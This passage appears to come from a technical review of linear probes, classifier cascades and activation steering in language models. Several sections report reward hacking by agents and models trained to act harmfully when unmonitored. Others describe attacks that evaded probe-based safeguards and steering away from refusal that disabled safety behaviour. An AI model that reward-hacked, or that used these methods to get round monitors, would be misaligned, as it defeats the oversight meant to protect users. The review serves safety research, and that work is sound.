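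The evidence suggests that the errors do differ. In DeepMind's tests, the cascade with the lowest error passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 3% according to an appendix) and did better than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade with about a fiftieth of Flash's inference cost also did better than Flash. The gain in accuracy is much less well established than the cost saving. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* identifies the best cascade from its results on the test data, which makes that cascade look slightly better than it would on new data.

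Cunningham and colleagues used only a lower threshold in their tests with bioweapon prompts. The average cost of such a cascade is

C = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless messages that reach the second. With a probe at 0.1% of the largest model's compute and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running the largest model on everything. In their tests, the best first stages were the moving-average probe and the retrained last layer. Both cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance.

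McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations closest to the probe's median score to a larger model and averaged the two classifiers' scores. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that read only 40% of the conversations in this way did as well as one that read them all. Half of the test examples were high-stakes, so the uncertain cases lay near the median. When only one message in 1,000 is positive, the messages near the median are ordinary harmless ones, so this rule would run the larger model on messages that don't need a second check. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend the rule for real use.

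### A probe in Anthropic's safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's safeguards against requests for dangerous weapons information. One model checked users' inputs and another checked the language model's outputs. Both were trained on synthetic data, and the system increased compute by 23%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced an earlier classifier system in three steps. They first used a single classifier that reads the input and output together, then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. At each step, people tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A method that worked for more than five of them counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

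| System | Compute, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

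The final system needs about a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of this reduction. Adding a small first-stage classifier and updating the models had already reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. In that version, the small classifier used about 77% of the compute and sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which needs almost no compute, leaves about 23% of that version's total. Sending 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier instead of 10% reduces this to about 13%, or an eighth of the previous version's compute.

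The second stage refuses fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges it receives, so the probe alone would be far too sensitive. For these exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). On about 7,000 earlier attempts to get past safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifiers' scores than those classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier works.

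Unlike the simple probes described earlier, this one reads the activations of every layer at once and has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it. Using fewer layers made it less accurate. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, so if a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the score for those words towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

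Cunningham and colleagues solved this by averaging scores over 16 tokens during training and giving more weight to positions with high averages:

loss = Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ, where pₜ = exp(s̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(s̄ⱼ)

Here s̄ₜ is the average score over the 16 tokens that end at t, and ℓₜ is the usual logistic regression error at that position. The probe can give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with little penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. Any high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty. Averaging and weighting each helped, and using both worked best.

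The evidence on compute is stronger than the evidence on robustness. One vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to show that the final system is safer than the two before it. The final system also refused slightly more requests in normal use than the earlier two. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

Still, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to evade the final system, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Few probes have had such a test. The 2025 Anthropic study had not included direct attacks on its probes, and it warned that a cascade's first stage might be easier to fool. If the probe gives a harmful message a low enough score, the larger model never sees it.

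DeepMind's results are less encouraging. When a language model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. A low error rate on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that a detector will stop people who can keep trying until something works.

### Reward hacking

The behaviour a detector has to catch can also come from the AI model itself. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks for AI agents. Its definition is broad and includes copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

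Goodfire computed a difference-in-means direction from simple synthetic examples of code. To check what it represented, the team searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests instead of in real use, and another described an image-processing model that hid information it would need later. Neither passage closely resembles the training examples, which suggests the direction represents something broader than a pattern in code.

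According to Goodfire, the probes caught cases that language models missed when they read the agents' written reasoning. A probe can still work when an agent leaves its intentions out of that reasoning. Probes also need much less computation for large sets of transcripts. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each had 2,000 tokens, a single H200 running a 70-billion-parameter model would take almost 11 years to read them all at the speed assumed earlier. A probe could score the activations that the agents had already produced in less than a minute of computation.

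False alarms are also less of a problem when the behaviour is this common. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, a probe that detects 95% of them with a 1% false positive rate is correct for 99% of the attempts it flags, compared with 9% if only one attempt in 1,000 involves reward hacking.

Sometimes a much simpler check than a probe is enough. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic problems graded by a deliberately flawed program. Linear probes detected almost every exploit, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching for particular strings. The model only learned obvious exploits, so the experiment couldn't test whether probes have an advantage with subtler ones.

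## How to steer a model with a direction

A probe can flag a reply that contains somebody's phone number. Steering can make the model less likely to write the number in the first place. The steps are:

1. Find a direction for the concept, such as the difference in means.
2. Choose which layers and tokens to edit.
3. Choose a steering strength.
4. Run the model and edit the activations at those places each time it computes them.
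5. Score the replies for the concept and, separately, for quality.
6. Repeat with other strengths, then test the best one on new prompts.

Steering needs more testing than detection, because a detector leaves the model's output alone while an edit can damage it.

### Three ways to edit an activation

The simplest edit is addition, here with the direction scaled to length 1:

h ← h + α·ŵ

This moves every edited token by the same amount, whether or not the concept was already there.

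To remove a concept, one can subtract its component, as in the earlier check on probes:

h ← h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

The dot product of the new activation with ŵ is zero. Later layers can write a component along ŵ back into the residual stream, so people usually repeat this edit at every layer.

Zero isn't always a neutral value, though. Suppose that activations on personal data average 7 along ŵ and activations on other text average 5. Removing the component sets both to 0, which is further from ordinary text than personal data was. It is then safer to set the component to the average for negative examples, m₋:

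h ← h + (m₋ − ŵ·h)ŵ

The third edit clamps an SAE latent, which means changing its value from fᵢ to a chosen v. Adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, h − ĥ, leaves only a shift along the latent's writing direction dᵢ, as in the earlier formula:

h ← ĥ + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ + (h − ĥ) = h + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

Templeton and colleagues used clamping to make Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Unlike addition, clamping changes the activation by an amount that depends on the latent's current value. If the latent is 0 on one token and 8 on another, clamping it to 10 adds 10 times the writing direction to the first token's activation and 2 times the writing direction to the second's. Running the encoder on the edited activation may not return exactly 10, because the detecting and writing directions differ.

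### Why the best classifier may steer badly

A classifier's weights have two jobs: they pick up the concept and they cancel noise. Only the first is useful for steering.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, negative activations average (0, 0) and positive ones average (1, 0), so the concept changes only the first entry. The best classifier's direction is (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second entry cancels noise that the two entries share. Adding the difference in means, (1, 0), to an average negative activation gives an average positive one. Adding the classifier's direction instead gives (1, −0.9). Among positive examples whose first entry is 1, the second entry averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so −0.9 is about two standard deviations below that average. If later layers use the second entry for something else, adding the classifier's direction changes that too.

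The probe's score can hide this problem. The score is measured along (1, −0.9), so adding the difference in means raises it by 1, while adding the classifier's direction raises it by 1.81. Scaling the second edit to raise the score by 1 gives (0.55, −0.50), which moves the first entry only 55% of the way to the positive average.

Haufe and colleagues described the general problem in 2014 for classifiers of brain recordings, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguished the weights that extract a signal from the pattern that the signal produces in the measurements. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern, up to scale. In the example,

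Σ(1, −0.9) = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

which points the same way as the difference in means. Someone who has only a probe's weights and a sample of activations can therefore still compute a better candidate for steering.

Difference in means is usually the better starting point because it is the average change in activations between the two classes. But it also includes everything else that differs between them. If all the positive examples are complaints, adding the direction will probably make the model complain. Matched pairs are therefore even more useful for steering than for detection.

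Difference in means has some experimental support. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, described earlier, it changed Llama 2's behaviour far more than logistic regression did. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports a smaller gap between the methods on 512 concepts, which covered fears, moods, famous people, academic experts and lovers of particular places.

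In one study, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for its thoughts on 400 general statements per concept, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with a prefix that told the model to play, for example, someone afraid of marriage. They computed a direction at each layer from the activations with and without the prefix. They then steered the model without any prefix, asked it five questions and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers fitted the concept. An answer counted as a success if it fitted the concept at any of several steering strengths.

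With activations from one fixed token, logistic regression beat difference in means for all four tokens tested, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. With a suitable token chosen for each layer, difference in means scored higher, at 74.4% against 69.7%. Gaps of this size may be partly noise. In another comparison, searching over more steering strengths lowered the score for one group of concepts from 78% to 73%, although extra attempts should never lower a score that counts only the best one. Difference in means is a sensible default, but a logistic regression direction is worth testing if it is already available.

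### Choosing tokens and layers

Steering a model with a direction requires choosing which tokens to read the activations that define the direction from, and which tokens to add the direction to. Davarmanesh and colleagues added it to every token, but found that the choice of which tokens to read from mattered more than most choices of method.

All their prompts ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. With the same method for computing the direction, the average success rate ranged from 26.6% for "assistant" to 61.3% for the opening marker. The best token also depended on the concept:

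| Concepts | Opening marker | Closing marker | Token chosen at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Famous people | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A poorly chosen token can produce a direction that is related to the concept but too general. In one example of steering towards a fear of bacteria, a direction from the closing marker led the model to describe its greatest fear as an endless nightmare. A direction from a better token led it to describe tapeworms in contaminated water.

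Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² possible combinations, too many to test. For the last column of the table, the researchers chose the token at each layer with the highest total attention weight on the prefix. They reasoned that this token would receive the most information about the concept. The method requires a prefix that states the concept, so it doesn't apply directly to examples written by users.

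You can steer a single layer, as Wu and colleagues did, or many. Middle layers are a common choice, but Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the best choice varied by model in tests on 25 concepts. Steering nearly all the layers worked best on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama 3.3 70B, steering around 70 of the 80 layers worked best, though steering half of them worked about as well. Steering the layers with the most significant attention to the prefix worked much better than steering those with the least.

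Edits at many layers add up because the residual stream carries each added vector forward. Adding the same unit vector at 31 layers with strength 0.6 would give a total strength of 18.6. The directions usually differ between layers, so the real total is smaller, but a strength that suits one layer can still be much too high when applied at all 31.

### Choosing the strength

Steering strengths don't transfer between models, even when every direction has length 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered nearly every layer of each model, using strengths of 0.55 to 0.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, 6 to 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 15 to 21 for Qwen2.5-32B.

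When steering with the difference in means, the distance between the class averages is a natural unit for steering strength. Adding the unscaled difference once moves an average negative activation to the positive average at that layer, so multiples such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 are reasonable to try first. Larger multiples may be necessary because later layers can partly undo the change.

The concept's score usually rises with strength at first, while the quality of the text falls, so a useful search must measure both. For each reply, a judge in Wu and colleagues' benchmark gives 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (q). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

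score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/q)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. A reply rated 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the other two qualities scores 1.2. A reply rated 2, 2 and 0 is useless and scores 0, although both replies have the same ordinary average of 1.33.

The final score should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the strength. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of their instructions and tested it on the other half. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead picked the best strength for each question after seeing the answers. Their success rates show how often at least one of the tested strengths worked, but a deployed system has to use a strength chosen in advance.

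For personal data, the concept score could be the share of replies that reveal a private phone number. The quality test should include harmless requests that need similar text, such as a request for a shop's public number. Otherwise, a steering strength that makes the model refuse every question about phones will look like a success.

### Directions trained for steering

Difference in means and logistic regression find a direction without checking what it does to the output. A supervised steering vector is instead trained on its effect. Wu and colleagues' version adds a learned vector w to every token and minimises

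loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x; h ← h + w)

Here x is an instruction, y is a reply that contains the concept, and P is the probability that the steered model assigns to each token of the reply. Gradient descent changes only w, not the model's weights. The gradient still has to pass back through the layers above the edit, so one pass over the data takes up to about as much compute as LoRA. The objective doesn't require w to have a low dot product with negative examples, so a good steering vector may be a poor detector.

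ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, combines this training with that of a detector. Each training step works as follows:

1. Score every token with the current direction: aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w).
2. Average the k highest scores in the text: m = (1/k) Σ aᵢ over the top k tokens.
3. Add the direction to every token with this average as its strength: hᵢ ← hᵢ + m·w.
4. Run the rest of the model and compute how well it predicts the reply.
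5. Add a penalty on the scores outside the top k, then update w to reduce the total:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x; edited h) + λ Σ aᵢ over the other tokens

Suppose k is 2 and four tokens score 6, 4, 0.5 and 0. The method adds 5w to all four tokens, where 5 is the mean of the top two scores, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the other two, or 0.5λ. If every token scores 0, w has no effect on the reply, so training favours a direction that both responds to the concept and helps the model write about it. The penalty pushes w to respond to only a few tokens.

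Step 2 needs the whole text, which doesn't exist yet when the model is generating a reply. So in use, ReFT-r1 steers by adding w at a fixed strength, as with difference in means, and uses only step 1 for detection.

Training a steering vector on the model's output can work with very little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained to raise or lower the probability of one target reply to one prompt. The test used models fine-tuned to choose harmful options in fictional scenarios only when the scenario said that nobody was monitoring them. A vector trained on a single prompt that said the model was being monitored made a model choose harmful options on other such prompts. People looking for hidden behaviour often have no set of positive examples to average, so a method that needs only one prompt is useful even if some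 of its vectors fail.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, found directions with a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a non-linear classifier that learns which directions in activation space affect its predictions. It predicts a label for an activation x from its similarity to the training activations:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

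K is 1 when x and z are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. L determines how fast it falls, and the matrix M determines how much a difference in each direction counts. The algorithm is:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit the classifier f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ). The weights are a = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where this K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training activations, y holds their labels, and λ is a penalty that can be zero.
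3. At each training activation, compute the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), the direction in which the prediction rises fastest.
4. Replace M with the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over all the training activations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then take the top eigenvector of M, the direction that most affects the predictions.

The labels determine the eigenvector's sign. Steering then adds the signed eigenvector at each layer, as usual. The method is fast because the table of similarities has only one row per training example.

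If f were linear, its gradient would be the same vector w everywhere. M would then be wwᵀ, and its top eigenvector would be the classifier's own direction, w scaled to length 1. The warning about noise-cancelling weights therefore applies to RFM in principle. But in the tests on 512 concepts, RFM steered better than difference in means, scoring 49.3% against 42.1% for the closing marker and 78.2% against 74.4% with a token chosen at each layer. So a classifier's direction can steer well, but only a steering test can show whether a particular one does.

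A later version of the study appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. The preprint used as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept. The *Science* study steered 512 concepts in open models, including Llama and DeepSeek. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. The researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude, because steering requires access to a model's activations.

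Steering improved performance on some narrow tasks, such as translating code from Python to C++. It could also disable safeguards. After the researchers steered a model away from the concept of refusal, it gave instructions for using cocaine and listed Social Security numbers. The preprint reports that online services accepted numbers from a similar test as valid, but a made-up number can have a valid format, and UC San Diego says it is unclear whether the numbers were real.

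The claim that the method can steer hundreds of concepts needs some qualification. When Davarmanesh and colleagues read from the closing marker, as the *Science* study had, RFM's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.3% and was only 10.3% for fears. Radhakrishnan, one of those colleagues, was also a lead author of the *Science* study.

Changing the labels as well as the tokens raised the average to 94.8%. The usual method assigns a label of 1 to every prompt that contains the prefix and 0 to every other prompt. But a prefix about a fear of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", so Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced each 1 with the attention weight on the prefix. Much of the gain doesn't depend on RFM, because the same change raised ordinary linear regression from 50.8% to 83.5%.

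On Llama 3.1 70B with 400 statements, the new labels averaged 72.5%, compared with 83.0% for the usual labels. With 1,200 statements, the new labels were only about one point better.

To monitor a model, Beaglehole and colleagues measured each layer's activation along that layer's top directions, joined the measurements from all the layers into one vector and fitted a second classifier to it. The table shows accuracy at detecting hallucinations (invented or false claims) from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column gives results for directions found on question answering and reused to check more general replies, and the last column gives results on a separate dataset, FAVA.

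| Detector | Question answering | General replies | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% |
| RFM, all layers | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% |

The non-linear RFM detectors did only slightly better than logistic regression on question answering. On general replies, logistic regression achieved most of the improvement by combining layers, without RFM. RFM's lead on FAVA is larger, but the margins of error there are about four points. GPT-4o with written instructions scored 65.2% on question answering and 66.9% on FAVA.

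### How steering fails

Too much strength makes text repetitive or incoherent, partly because most models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. Suppose that an activation has length 100 and an edit adds a vector at a right angle to it. After rescaling to a fixed length, the original activation's contribution shrinks as the added vector grows:

| Length of the added vector | Original contribution that remains |
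|---|---|
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 300 | 32% |

At a very high steering strength, the next layer receives nearly the same input for every token, so the model loses the information it needs to continue the text.

Damage can begin well before the text looks wrong. *a sober look at steering vectors for llms* reports that steering vectors tend to make models perform worse, often by a large amount, and that many studies don't measure this properly. The post recommends running the steered model on small versions of standard benchmarks. It also recommends measuring the change in perplexity on well-written text:

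perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. If steering raises perplexity on text unrelated to the concept, the edit has made the model worse at predicting text it should not have affected.

The same edit can also work on one prompt and fail on another. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a vector's effect varies widely between inputs. It warns that vectors may be less reliable for behaviour that a model doesn't normally produce, which is often what people want from steering.

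Some of these failures can be predicted before the model generates any text, using the difference between the positive and negative activations for each matched pair of examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when these differences point in similar directions and when the two classes are further apart.

If each of n differences has length 1 and their average cosine similarity is c, the length of their mean is

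√(c + (1 − c)/n)

For 100 pairs whose differences are scaled to length 1, an average cosine similarity of 0.5 between the differences gives a mean of length 0.71. A similarity of 0.05 gives 0.24, so the mean describes very little of what changes in any one pair. For instance, if the differences for addresses and phone numbers point in different directions, two steering vectors may work better than one for all personal data.

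Another possible remedy is to make the steering strength depend on the activation. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined a case in which GPT-6 Astra made Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights directly. The small model often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short synthetic texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction, and changed some weight matrices in the feedforward blocks.

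Wang and colleagues showed that this edit is a form of steering. If a layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W, adding the matrix dsᵀ to W gives

(W + dsᵀ)x = Wx + (s·x)d

The edit moves the output along the fixed direction d, by an amount that depends on x. Because the edit is part of the weights, it adds no computation when the model runs. Training s, called a sensing vector, could improve the results further. The short synthetic texts gave a better direction than the small model's real attempts at mathematics.

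Some models can recover from steering while they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards unrelated topics, such as body positions during a mathematics question. The model sometimes corrected itself after its answer had gone off topic. A test should therefore let the model finish its reply, because the first few sentences can exaggerate the effect of steering. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards harmful content, so it is unclear whether this recovery would protect a model from an attacker.

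A test of steering should also measure the behaviour that matters, which a questionnaire may not do. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of finding steering vectors on four open models. They applied each vector at the same strength while the model answered questions about its attitude to risk and while it performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the answers and the behaviour. A steered model that says it will protect personal data may therefore still write out a phone number.

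### One vector for four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples in common language models to two predictions of the view that a direction stands for a concept. The predictions are that a larger multiple of the direction means more of the concept, and that the sum of two directions means both concepts at once. Steering by addition is often taken as evidence for this view.

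In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄, one for each of four tasks, such as writing replies with negative sentiment. Adding α₁v steered the model to perform only the first task, adding α₂v only the second, and so on. If v stood for one concept, changing the strength would have produced more or less of the same behaviour.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered for their own task. Their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

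These results are possible because the layers after the edit are non-linear, so the model can respond in four unrelated ways to four edited activations that lie on one line. Gradient descent adjusted the thousands of numbers in v until the model responded this way.

Hewitt trained the vectors to behave like this, so one could object that a difference in means computed from ordinary text may never do so. He replies that averages of activations are not clearly more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent, which steer better, and he invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. The objection still matters in practice, because the experiments show that such vectors exist, not that people are likely to find one by accident. Sums do sometimes work as expected. Beaglehole and colleagues added directions for dishonesty and Shakespearean English and got dishonest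 answers in Shakespearean English.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors represent the concepts they steer for, using vectors that weren't designed as counterexamples. If a vector represents a concept, breaking it down with an SAE should reveal the latent for that concept. Shukla tried this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching latent was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no more often than chance. The SAE could be the reason, since latents often have poor labels and SAEs are trained on whole activations, not steering vectors. But the result doesn't support the idea that a vector must represent a concept to steer for it.

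Hewitt's experiments give much less reason to doubt linear probes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two parts of the linear representation hypothesis: that activations contain concepts as a sum of directions, and that a linear readout can recover them. Both parts concern activations the model computes by itself, but Hewitt tested how the model responds to activations that somebody has changed. A probe that detects personal data in realistic messages is still a good detector, and Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well and that some directions may be linear.

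The experiments suggest that a steering vector that works at one strength may have a different effect at twice that strength, and that two vectors that work separately may not work together. Each strength and combination that a deployed system will use therefore needs its own test.

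## Steering compared with fine-tuning, prompting and SAE latents

A company that wants its AI agent to stop writing out phone numbers can use a steering vector, put an instruction in the prompt, fine-tune the model or suppress an SAE latent. AXBENCH compared methods of all these kinds on the same concepts, and many later studies have reused its data and scoring.

### What AXBENCH tested

Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. They fine-tuned the models on only the positive half of each concept's 144 examples. For prompting, they had another language model write an instruction to work the concept into the reply, then placed it before the user's request.

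The test requests came from a general collection, so they were usually unrelated to the concept. If a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge were asked for a recipe, a good reply would contain a usable recipe and mention the bridge. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the reply's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

A reply scores 0 if it is rated 0 for the concept, relevance or fluency, and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.24 therefore means that at least 76% of the replies scored 0.

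This strictness is justified because stronger steering can raise the concept rating while making the text worse. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength of a difference-in-means vector on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, raised the concept rating from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered the harmonic mean of fluency and relevance from 1.01 to 0.25. At much higher strengths, the judge gave even higher concept ratings to incoherent text.

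The table shows the average AUROC for detection and the average score for steering. Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model, with 20 concepts per layer.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 | – | 0.676 |
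| LoRA | – | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.149 | 0.165 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.124 | 0.131 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.095 | 0.116 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.093 | 0.104 | 0.098 |
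| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.026 |

A direction's AUROC is a poor guide to how well it will steer. The linear probe detected concepts well, with an AUROC not significantly different from that of difference in means or ReFT-r1, but at least 90% of its steered replies got a zero rating. One reason, explained earlier, is that part of a probe's direction only cancels noise. Detection and steering also differed for SAE latents. Choosing each latent by its AUROC on the training examples, instead of by its description, greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

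The gap between probes and difference in means isn't always this large, as the tests by Davarmanesh and colleagues showed.

Prompting was the only method that improved much with model size. On the 2B model, LoReFT did about as well as prompting, and full fine-tuning did slightly worse.

### LoReFT

LoReFT, a form of low-rank representation fine-tuning, lies between steering and fine-tuning. It leaves the weights alone and edits activations, but the edit depends on the activation:

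h ← h + U(Vh + c − Uᵀh)

The r columns of U are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Uᵀh gives the activation's components along these vectors, and Vh + c gives the r values that replace them. The rest of the activation stays the same. Gradient descent fits U, V and c to the sample replies.

With r = 1 and V = 0, LoReFT sets one component of the activation to the fixed value c. This is the same edit used earlier to move an activation to the average of the negative examples. With r = 4 on Gemma 2 9B, LoReFT has 28,676 trainable numbers per layer, compared with 3,584 for a steering vector. It edits activations only at prompt tokens, and attention carries the effect into the reply.

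### Weaknesses of the benchmark

Taking concepts from SAE labels helps the SAE because each concept should have its own latent. But if a label is wrong, steering with the latent produces the wrong concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAE's low scores.

Some of the other methods were also weaker than they could have been. LoRA and LoReFT edited only four layers, according to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best when applied to every layer. The supervised steering vector came last largely because Wu and colleagues trained it at a single fixed strength. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that varying the strength during training raises the score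 from 0.072 to 0.663 at layer 10 of the 2B model.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge also makes mistakes, such as giving a concept rating of 0 to replies that fully matched the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular methods.

Repeating the benchmark can also change scores a lot. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reran the SAE test on Gemma 2 9B and got 0.293 at layer 20, compared with 0.191 in Wu and colleagues' test, and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with 0.140. They suggest that different test requests or an unstable judge could explain the change. A difference of 0.1 between scores from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

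Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train models to follow instructions. The objection is fair when comparing how well methods locate a concept inside the model. But someone who only wants to change the model's behavior can still benefit from this advantage, since the developer has already done that training.

### Choosing SAE latents by their effect

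Arad and colleagues argue that SAE latents did badly in AXBENCH because people usually choose them by the texts that activate them. A latent can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. To find latents that affect the output, they compute an output score, which needs no labelled texts:

1. Pass the latent's writing direction through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, to find the 20 tokens that it promotes most.
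2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with and without strongly amplifying the latent.
3. Each time, take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and multiply its probability p by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the result without amplification from the result with it.

One latent that responded to the word "primary" had an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, which promoted the word "hair", had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a readable sentence about a girl's hair. Latents with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers, while those that best matched their input were in the first half, and few latents had high output scores and also matched their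 input well.

Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AXBENCH score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing against the scores in the original benchmark. The gains over their own rerun are 86% and 21%. The filter also drops every concept whose latent scores below 0.1, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all 500 concepts.

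*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering, and suggests adding latents whose directions are similar to a probe's. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) instead optimises the latents directly. This beat optimisation without sparse latents at five of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals, though at one level the scores were nearly equal (1.399 and 1.389).

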